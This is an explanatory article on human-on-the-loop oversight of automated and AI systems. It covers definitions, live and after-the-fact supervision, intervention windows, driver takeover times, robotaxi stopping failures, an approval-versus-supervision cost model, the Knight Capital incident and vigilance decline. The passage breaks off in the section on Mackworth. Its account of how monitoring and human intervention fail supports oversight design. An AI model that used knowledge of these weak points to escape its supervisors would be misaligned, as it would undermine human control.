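# Human-on-the-loop oversight: AI that acts on its own while people monitor and intervene

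## What it means for a human to be on the loop

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an AI system acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop, change or reverse what it does. This falls between requiring a person's approval for every action and leaving the system unsupervised. Companies use it for driverless vehicles that staff monitor remotely and for software that removes harmful posts from online platforms. Armed forces use it for some weapons.

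A driverless bus illustrates the differences. The bus has stopped, the passengers have got on, and the sensors register that the doors are clear. One bus company might keep the bus at the stop until a control-room employee has checked the camera picture and pressed a button. Another might let the bus pull away by itself, but give the employee the same picture and a button to hold it back. A third might let the bus pull away with nobody watching.

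If the employee leaves the desk for ten minutes, the bus that needs a button press waits with its passengers inside. The bus that keeps going unless the employee stops it continues its route, and if its sensors miss a coat caught in the door, nobody is there to intervene. The bus that nobody watches runs as it did before.

A human on the loop can prevent, change or override what a system does, but the system can act without them. An employee who can hold back a bus that would otherwise leave on its own is on the loop. If the bus could not leave until the employee pressed a button, they would be in the loop, because the system's decision could not take effect without them. The person on the loop is the supervisor, whatever their job title (remote operator, moderator, controller). The system's default action is what it does if nobody intervenes, which for the supervised bus is to leave.

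### Where the term comes from

The loop in "human on the loop" is a control loop, in which a controller measures something, compares the measurement with a goal, acts, and measures again. A driver steering a car does this with eyes and hands, many times a minute. Once a computer does the measuring and steering, the driver is outside that loop but may still choose the speed, watch the road and take the wheel back.

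Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied this position under the name "supervisory control". *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes people "setting initial conditions for, monitoring and intermittently adjusting" a computer that runs the control loop itself. The report came from a workshop of nine specialists, and its examples include power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems. Sheridan and Hennessy added that government and industry seemed bound to adopt such systems whether or not anyone was ready to design them well.

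A mechanical arm that MIT researchers were building in the late 1970s, with underwater work in mind, illustrates supervisory control. The operator could teach the arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, start the whole sequence with one button, and take back control partway through by pulling the control stick or pressing stop. Teaching the arm was as much a part of the operator's job as watching it, so supervisory control is broader than being on the loop.

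*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have an especially long history in the debate about autonomous weapons, because there the difference bears on whether a use of force is lawful. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), draws much the same distinction in other words, and its glossary has no entry for "on the loop". It defines "semi-autonomous" weapons as those that engage only targets an operator has selected, and "autonomous" weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. "Operator-supervised" autonomous weapons are designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

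Under these definitions, an operator-supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon. However, supervised weapons that defend a base or vessel against sudden or massed attack, and that target objects rather than people, do not need the senior approval that most other autonomous weapons do. A weapon counts as supervised only if the operator can stop an engagement before the damage occurs. The semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles, for which a person chooses the target but need not be able to call the missile back, so someone can be in the loop for that choice and have no control over what follows.

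In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) examines the 2023 update to the policy, the first major one since he led the working group that drafted the original in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version drops the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is less alarming than it looks.

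Military writers do not all use "on the loop" in the sense that the operator-supervised category suggests, where the person on the loop can stop the system. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, written for a NATO-affiliated centre on air power, Cowen and Williams (2021) give the person *in* the loop complete control to start or stop the automation, and the person *on* the loop control over its planning only.

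European policy added another version in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which gives three definitions alongside the ethics guidelines of an expert group that the Commission had set up. "Human in the loop" means human intervention in every decision cycle, which "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". "Human on the loop" means being able to intervene while the system is being designed and to monitor it once it runs. "Human in command" means overseeing the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and deciding when to use it or whether to use it at all. Only "in command" includes the ability to override a decision. Taken literally, the definitions would count someone as on the loop even if they could watch a running system but not stop it. The experts probably did not intend that, but a company looking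 for the cheapest way to comply could read it that way.

### Gates and switches

Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, think the problem starts with describing people by their position relative to a loop. They note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly prompts to label examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The learning system stops getting labels if the annotator leaves, whereas the hiring recommendation stands even if the manager is absent.

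Baum and Laux define the terms by what the person's contribution causes. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process needs that person's contribution to produce a decision that takes effect. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its decisions without that person when nobody interferes, but the person could still step in to prevent, modify or override a decision or the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

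How often a person steps in does not determine whether they are on the loop. A supervisor who holds back half of all buses is still on the loop, because each of those buses would otherwise have left. The supervisor's intervention was necessary to keep those buses from leaving, and Baum and Laux grant that at such a moment a person on the loop can look just like a person in it. The difference is that the other buses leave without the supervisor doing anything.

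A person on the loop can intervene by acting on the machine, on its output before it takes effect, on the tools or judgment of someone working inside the process, or on the organisation around it. One process can therefore have people both in the loop and on it. For example, a radiologist in the loop must sign every AI-assisted diagnosis, and a senior colleague on the loop can step in when there are problems with the sign-offs.

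Engineers have ordered these arrangements by level of automation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels in a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, condensed them into the version most people now cite. The right-hand column below adds what happens at each level if the person stays silent.

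| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No act |
| 2–4 | Suggests options: all of them, a few, or one | No act |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No act |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | The computer acts |
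| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | The computer acts |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is one of nine on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it is the only one that changes the kind of role the person has. At level 5 the system needs the person's approval to act, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. The right-hand column supports their claim. The levels above 6 are harder to classify. A person who learns of an act at level 7 may or may not be able to undo it, and the scale doesn't distinguish between these cases. By level 10, nobody is meaningfully on the loop. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

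Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop matters because people get distracted, fall ill and take breaks. If the person doesn't respond, a system that needs approval waits, while a system that acts unless stopped goes ahead, even if it is making a mistake. Which is worse depends on the job. A missile defence fails if it waits ten minutes, but a bus that waits that long at a stop does little harm.

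### When the supervisor acts

Baum and Laux sort the people on the loop by the moment at which they exert their influence. They count three modes.

Live supervision (their word is "synchronous") means monitoring a system while it runs, with the power to intervene before a particular act takes full effect. The employee with the hold button does this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, regards it as potentially the most consequential kind of oversight. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls live supervision the "critical window" in which someone can still prevent harm.

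Supervision can be live even when it is delayed. Baum and Laux give the example of an organisation that releases a batch of decisions only after someone has reviewed it. They count this as live supervision because the reviewer can still act before anything takes effect. But the example fits poorly with their own definitions. If the batch cannot go out until the reviewer has finished, the reviewer is a gate. The reviewer is on the loop only if the batch goes out on schedule whether or not anyone has looked at it.

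After-the-fact review means checking acts once they have taken effect, either to reverse them or to correct the system. Baum and Laux's "asynchronous" mode covers only correction, in which somebody reads the daily logs or carries out a weekly audit, then adjusts a parameter or has the system retrained. Their scheme has no obvious place for reversal. Suppose a bank's software rejects a credit card application, the rejection takes effect at once, and a clerk looks at the file a week later and grants the card. The clerk acted too late to be a live supervisor, but still changed the decision itself. After-the-fact review should include this arrangement because it is so common.

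Preset limits ("anticipatory" oversight) restrict what the system may do, and people revise them based on how it behaves. For example, a city might require driverless buses to stop when fog blocks their sensors. Baum and Laux write that the other two modes concern whether a given decision was acceptable, while this one concerns whether "the space of permissible decisions" is "adequately constrained".

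Baum and Laux consider people to be on the loop only if three conditions hold. They must set the limit for a system in service, and set it for a particular deployment rather than for the product in general. They must also be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limit accordingly, so a choice that nobody can revisit counts only as design. Without these conditions, every engineer would be on the loop, because every design choice constrains what a machine will do later.

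Even with these conditions, preset limits stretch the phrase "a human on the loop", which suggests someone awake, because the person who sets them may be asleep when the system acts. Baum and Laux acknowledge that only live supervision can change an individual decision before it takes effect. They include the other modes because each leaves people with real corrective influence over a process that runs without them. They also suggest that preset limits may remain workable for AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) that are too fast, too opaque and operate at too large a scale for anyone to react. They leave that idea for later work.

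Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight by who does it, which is closer to how an organisation would set it up. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report. A system designer watches for gradual decline across many patients and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer uses patient reports to order a retraining. The radiologist is the live supervisor, while the designer can catch a slow drift that every radiologist has missed because no single report would reveal it.

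### What makes a supervisor an overseer

The definition of being on the loop is easy to satisfy because it requires only that some possible intervention would work. An untrained night guard with a tablet on the desk might qualify.

Baum and Laux therefore use a separate term, "human overseer", for somebody who meets a higher standard. An overseer is systematically prepared for the task, is in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, and can thereby substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. The night guard is not prepared. An expert whose screen refreshes once an hour is prepared but is not in a position to monitor and intervene. A trained employee with a live picture meets both conditions, but reduces very little risk if the stop command always reaches the bus after it has left.

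The weak point of the definition is the word "substantially", as Baum and Laux acknowledge, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" against which to set a threshold. Gaube and colleagues similarly define oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They add that oversight has to be set up deliberately, by assigning people to it, training them and giving them a place in the organisation. Otherwise, they warn, people can end up responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so.

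Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding things that oversight can achieve. People can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They can detect errors in its output. At best, they intervene only on the errors, and do so well enough that person and system together perform better than either would alone. These tasks require different skills, so someone who can take over when the system fails may still be poor at spotting an error in output that the system reports with full confidence.

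Baum and Laux treat the source of a person's judgment as a second dimension, independent of the person's position. The safety operator of a fleet of warehouse robots uses camera feeds and aggregate figures to form a view of what is happening in the building. A clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care may, after long use, have learned to see danger the way the system's predictions present it. Both can override, but the clinician is checking the system with a sense of risk that the system helped to form, and may well share any blind spot it has.

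A person who has to keep a process moving and also stop it when it goes wrong has an interest in not stopping it. Baum and Laux do not think this rules out giving one person both jobs, since sometimes no one else is available. They suggest having an independent person at another level review overall patterns or compliance, or designing the interface to show where the operator's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. They concede that neither measure removes the conflict.

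### Four hard cases

A moderator's screen might show an account, a reason for deleting it, and a sixty-second countdown beside a button marked "cancel". If the software deletes the account at zero unless the moderator cancels, the moderator is on the loop, at level 6 of the scale. If the software drops the proposal unless somebody confirms it, the moderator is in the loop, although the screen may look almost the same. Being on the loop also requires enough time to cancel, so a countdown of a tenth of a second would leave nobody on the loop. In two seconds someone could occasionally cancel, which meets the bare definition but is probably not enough for oversight.

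An official who must click "approve" on several hundred computer-made decisions a day may do so mechanically. Baum and Laux still classify the official as in the loop, because no decision takes effect without the click. In most other respects the arrangement is automatic. The EDPS adopts the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make under the influence of a system's recommendations. Its example is the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

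AI agents bring the same problem to ordinary office work. They repeatedly ask their users for permission, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Requiring approval gives little protection if people always grant it. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared supervisor with a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory approver, and they interpret the EU AI Act's requirement for effective oversight accordingly. This is a serious argument for being on the loop, but it depends on the supervisor being well prepared. It doesn't show which arrangement is better when the supervisor and the approver are both bored.

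A supervisor may watch all day and rightly do nothing because every bus leaves the stop safely. The supervisor has no effect on those departures but is ready to intervene if one is unsafe. Baum and Laux regard this readiness as a large part of effective oversight. A lifeguard is likewise useful on days when nobody needs rescuing. But supervision is hard to assess from the record, because on a day without errors the log is the same whether the supervisor was alert or asleep. A low count of interventions is consistent with a good system, a bad supervisor, or both.

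A car's emergency braking software detects a pedestrian and brakes before anyone could have reacted. Baum and Laux conclude that nobody supervises that decision live, even if a person is in the driving seat looking straight ahead. If people can adjust the braking's sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers, they are on the loop through preset limits. Otherwise, the braking is a matter of design and no human is on its loop.

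The same car might need the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, but choose its own route unless the driver overrules it. The driver is then in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and neither for the braking. Whether a human is on the loop therefore depends on the decision in question. Another vehicle might drive itself most of the time but stop to ask a remote employee about anything unfamiliar. As a whole, this arrangement fits neither definition, because the vehicle sometimes needs a person and sometimes does not. If each decision is considered separately, the employee is in the loop when the vehicle asks a question and on the loop while it drives, provided that the employee can intervene.

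### Wider uses of the phrase

Many people ignore the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop". Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" for any approach in which people actively take part in a system's operation, whether by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace this broad sense to three traditions that have merged. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm; in the weapons debate, the human authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, the human's responses serve as training material.

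Within a few minutes, someone working with an AI agent can approve one step, review another that has already happened, and produce data for the next version of the model. Mitchell and colleagues study how this affects the person's attention and skill. A broad term is sensible for that purpose, because fatigue does not depend on whether the system has to wait for the person. But the term describes a safeguard poorly, because a company that announces "a human in the loop" in this broad sense has not told its customers whether the system waits for that human before acting.

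Others see a continuum of control and doubt that any single line matters so much. The ten levels are most naturally read this way, and the reading suits their purpose, since Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. A designer can let a computer gather and analyse all the information and still leave the choice to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and a scale with many steps lets designers ask how the work changes at each one.

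Baum and Laux describe their distinction as complementary to the levels, which seems right. This causal distinction identifies what happens when nobody responds, which is what to look for in a contract, regulation or accident report. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to respond, or to respond well, which is a matter of degree. A supervisor with an hour to veto an act and one with two seconds hold the same position in their scheme, though only the first has time to consult someone.

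## How much time there is to intervene, and what can be undone

A supervisor who can stop a system is useful only if the stop comes soon enough. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of an error and the moment when nobody can prevent or undo the harm any longer. For an intervention to help, all of its steps must fit inside that window:

time to detect + signal delay + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time to irreversible harm

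Suppose the driverless bus pulls away with a passenger's coat caught in its door. The control-room employee needs two seconds to notice the coat on camera, three to realise that somebody is wearing it, and one to decide to press the button. Transmitting the picture and the command takes another half second, and braking takes two, so the bus stops after eight and a half seconds. That is soon enough if the passenger can run alongside for ten seconds, but too late if they fall after six, even though the employee made no mistake.

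Whether an intervention comes in time depends on the total time it takes to detect a problem and respond, so a better camera helps little if the brakes are slow. When harm follows the first sign almost immediately, as in emergency braking, people can't react in time and only limits set in advance can help.

### What lengthens each step

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, which closely matches the steps on the left of the inequality. They note that detection takes longer when the relevant information is hidden, late or scattered across several systems.

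Signal delay slows a remote supervisor twice, first when the picture is sent and again when the command travels back. The delay matters most when the supervisor is steering. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), an analysis of driving data from Las Vegas, lists latency and the loss of physical feedback from the vehicle among the problems that affect remote drivers' perception and control. For an employee whose only control is a hold button, half a second of delay is usually a small part of the total time taken to intervene.

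Supervisors take longer to understand a problem if the system cannot report what is wrong. They take longer to decide what to do if they have to ask permission, lack a rule for the situation or expect to get in trouble for stopping a bus without good cause. An intervention may take effect in the time a vehicle needs to brake, but it can take weeks if the only remedy is to retrain the model.

### How quickly people take over a car

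Researchers have measured these delays most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they need the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the moment the car asked for help, or a hazard appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

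Much of that range reflects how long the drivers had to take over. In the study with the slowest average, the car gave a sixty-second countdown, and drivers used about twenty seconds of it. Across the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position first.

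Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts that used sound or vibration than to visual alerts alone, although only a few studies made that comparison. They were also a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. The averages should therefore be treated with caution, because most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a supervisor at work may be meeting a particular failure for the first time.

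The figures also leave out part of what a supervisor has to do. In 486 of the 520 cases the car asked the driver to take over, so the driver did not have to notice the failure unaided. Timing ended at the driver's first response, whether or not it was sensible, and before the car had slowed down. Zhang and colleagues point to studies in which hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously. The averages also exclude drivers who never reacted.

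Nearly all the studies used simulators, but this may not have exaggerated how fast people respond. Zhang and colleagues suspect that drivers feel less urgency in a simulator because they perceive less risk. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

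The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues propose predicting the takeover time for each driver and situation, then adding a buffer. They warn against making the buffer too long, since drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any safe amount of warning, because crashes may depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages provide little information about those cases.

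### Why a remote supervisor starts further behind

Even a distracted driver is in the car and has some sense of the road, the speed and the weather, but a remote supervisor may have been dealing with a different vehicle on a different street ten seconds earlier. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes this person as "dropping in" to a scene with no prior exposure to it. The video conveys less depth than the view from the driver's seat, the sound is worse or missing, and the supervisor cannot feel the vehicle move. But the vehicle's sensors may reveal things that a driver would miss.

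In one experiment that Mutzenich and colleagues review, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to place the cars well, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, remote operators took about 29 seconds to grasp the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned path had failed, and 162 seconds when it asked for help without giving a cause. These vehicles were crossing rough ground, so the exact figures may not apply to vehicles carrying passengers through city traffic. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a useful error message can save more time than a faster network connection.

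If remote supervisors need half a minute to understand what they are looking at, they cannot prevent a collision that is three seconds away, so the vehicle's software has to handle it without them.

### Stopping, reversing and compensating

Stopping an AI system limits further harm, reversing its actions restores the earlier state, and compensating people gives them something in return for harm that remains. Suppose a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes a thousand accounts. A supervisor can stop it from freezing more and unfreeze those accounts, but the bank can only compensate a customer whose rent payment has already bounced.

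People can therefore often still intervene after an act takes effect. The bank's freezes took effect immediately, but the supervisor could still reverse most of the harm an hour later. But reversal also has a deadline. A platform can restore a deleted account only while it still has a copy of the data, and an owner who gets the account back after a week has still gone that week without it.

Supervisors also need interventions less drastic than an emergency stop. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that an intervention should normally let the system resume afterwards. In his example of a car that parks itself, the driver might pause it while small children walk past, briefly take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree, or have it change direction further from the tree than usual, just this once. In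 software that decides individual cases, the equivalents are rejecting or modifying one decision, or changing a threshold for that case only.

Herrmann wants all these interventions to expire automatically, so that nobody can forget to switch the system back. If people have to correct a system repeatedly, he thinks they should reconfigure or replace it. Supervisors can probably also decide faster when a pause is easy to undo, because a mistaken pause does little damage.

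### Safe fallback states

A system can give its supervisor more time by entering a safe fallback state, a condition it can reach by itself and hold until a person responds. For an automated vehicle this is the minimal risk condition, usually a stop out of the way of traffic. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, describes the usual sequence. The vehicle notifies the remote operator while it is already carrying out the manoeuvre to reach this condition. The operator connects, assesses the scene, and takes over once the vehicle is in a safe state, which is likely to be a standstill.

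The supervisor is no faster than before, but has more time before irreversible harm occurs. A 162-second delay is annoying when the car is parked, but would be far too long for a supervisor to intervene if it were moving.

Stopping and asking for help works only if the system detects a problem. The bus whose sensors miss the coat will not do either. Stopping must also be safe, and *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in which it was not. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent fourteen to hospital, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in traffic lanes in a neighbourhood with narrow streets and could not clear the way. In another case, a car ran over a pedestrian and stopped suddenly with the person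 pinned under a tyre.

Tandon and colleagues trace these failures to an assumption behind the minimal risk condition, that the surroundings can adapt to a vehicle that is slow or stationary. Other drivers can usually go around a stopped car, but an ambulance in a narrow street may not be able to. The cases show that engineers can't treat a stop as safe without considering where it happens. Because they come from news reports and public hearings, they can't be used to estimate how often stopping does harm or how many crashes it has prevented.

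Passengers may also be in danger when a car stops. Spooky (2026) relays an account by traffic police in Wuhan, China, in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, a post on the website Oddity Central. More than a hundred robotaxis run by Apollo Go stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026. Some passengers remained inside for up to ninety minutes, either unable to open the doors or afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

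A fallback state also has to last until help arrives. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. A supervisor may understand the problem and still be unable to move a car with a flat battery. Some systems, such as an aeroplane in flight, have no equivalent of parking.

### When supervision costs less than approval

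Even when a supervisor has enough time, it may be better to require approval for every act. A simple model compares the two arrangements by their average cost per act:

- Approval costs c + p(1 − g)H
- Supervision costs p[d·h + (1 − d)H]

Here c is the cost of the delay and review that approval adds to each act, p is the error rate, and H is the full harm of an error. An approver catches a share g of errors before they take effect. A supervisor catches a share d in time to correct them, and h is the harm left after correction.

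A company that requires approval pays c for every act, including all the correct ones, and suffers the full harm of each error that the approver misses. Under supervision, correct acts cost nothing extra, but even an error that the supervisor catches leaves some harm behind. Supervision is cheaper when

c > p[d·h + (g − d)H]

Suppose one act in 200 is an error. An error does $100 of harm, or $10 if somebody corrects it. Approval costs $0.10 per act, and the approver catches 80% of errors before they do harm. The supervisor catches 70% afterwards, in time to correct them. Approval then costs $0.10 + 0.005 × 0.2 × $100 = $0.20 per act, and supervision costs 0.005 × (0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $100) = $0.185. Supervision is slightly cheaper even though the supervisor misses more errors.

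If nobody can undo anything, h equals H and the cost of supervision rises to $0.50, while approval still costs $0.20. The share of errors the supervisor catches no longer matters, because catching an error doesn't help if nobody can correct it. Supervision would be cheaper only if approval cost more than $0.40 per act.

| Change from the starting figures | Approval, per act | Supervision, per act |
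|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | $0.185 |
| Supervisor catches 60% of errors, not 70% | $0.20 | $0.23 |
| Approver catches 60% of errors, not 80% | $0.30 | $0.185 |
| One act in 100 is an error, not one in 200 | $0.30 | $0.37 |
| Nobody can undo the harm | $0.20 | $0.50 |

In the starting case, supervision loses its advantage if the supervisor catches fewer than two thirds of the errors, or if a corrected error still does more than about $14 of harm. The share of errors caught, d, depends on the intervention window, since an error that the supervisor notices too late counts as a miss. Approval becomes less effective when constant requests wear down the approver, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, because the approver catches fewer errors while the company still pays for every review.

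The model omits the supervisor's wages, which can easily reverse the result. Supervision saves only 1.5 cents per act in the starting case, so a supervisor who costs $30 an hour would have to cover 2,000 acts an hour to break even. A supervisor probably couldn't still catch 70% of the errors at that pace. The model also omits the cost of false alarms, when a supervisor stops something that was going well, and it adds up everyone's costs as if one party paid them all. A company that saves on reviews while its customers bear the harm may prefer supervision even where approval would be cheaper overall.

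Another simplification is that errors arrive one at a time. Real errors often come in clusters, because many machines run the same software and share its faults. If a hundred robotaxis stop at once, they can overwhelm the people supervising them, who then catch a smaller share of the errors in time, just when the harm is greatest. But clusters can also make supervision more valuable, because someone who recognises the first error may be able to prevent the rest.

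### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a single software fault produced millions of erroneous orders at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates securities markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

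Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function would still stop. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no colleague checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so on the eighth server that setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

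The first sign came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began e-mailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them as they arrived. Knight therefore had 89 minutes to fix the fault before the runaway trading began, but did not act in that time.

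After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they took much longer to understand it. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the buildup came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and didn't show the account's limit, so staff had to know it already.

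Knight also had no procedure for handling this kind of incident. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Stopping the router could prevent further trades, but Knight still bore the losses on the positions it had already acquired.

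The router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have vetoed them individually. But staff could have disconnected it without knowing what was wrong, as long as they had a strong suspicion and the authority to act. They needed to find the cause only to repair it. Knight looked for the cause first, so the most useful step, disconnecting the router, had to wait for the slowest one.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required US brokers to have automatic controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a firm past preset capital thresholds, orders with erroneous prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not linked it to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns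 for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

The SEC also criticised Knight for having no procedures to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's commentary, highlights the need for controls that halt a system when it malfunctions. Traders call such a control a kill switch. It shuts off the whole system rather than blocking particular orders, as a limit does. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

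With an automatic limit, a computer compares each order with a set number before sending it, so a person doesn't have to detect the problem, understand it and decide what to do. This suits trading because holding back an order usually does far less damage than a runaway router. People still have to choose the limits and revise them when something goes wrong. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. It tightened the controls on the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

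## Whether a person watching will notice a failure

Automatic limits stop only the errors that somebody thought to set a limit for. With any other failure, nobody can intervene until the supervisor notices it. Gaube and colleagues note that this depends on both how detectable the error is and the supervisor's ability to detect it. Psychologists have measured that ability since the 1940s, and it is worst when people watch a system that seldom fails, which is what supervisors most often do.

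### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial process can worsen problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably. But they can automate only the parts they know how to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

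Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. A former expert who now only watches a computer may have become a beginner again. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, and then need more skill than usual.

A person taking over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor who must take over within seconds has to act on much less information.

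A computer installed because it does a job better than a person is also hard for a person to monitor. If it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that if human judgment was inadequate for the job in the first place.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank leaks and the controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it drops fast. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor their own controls for unusual movements.

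To keep skills from fading, she recommends that operators practice, either by taking manual control for a short time in every shift or by using a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she argues that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice on the job, so they may need the most expensive training. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

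*Ironies of Automation* is an argument and reports no new experiment. Its most important claim for supervisors is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Bainbridge took this claim from Norman Mackworth's work, but Mackworth's results support a weaker version of it.

### How attention declines during a watch

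During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and they missed more of them the longer they had been on watch. According to Noyes, radar operators worked eight-hour shifts. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out how long a watch should be.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's clock test, in which a pointer moved around a blank white face by the same distance every second. Roughly once every two minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

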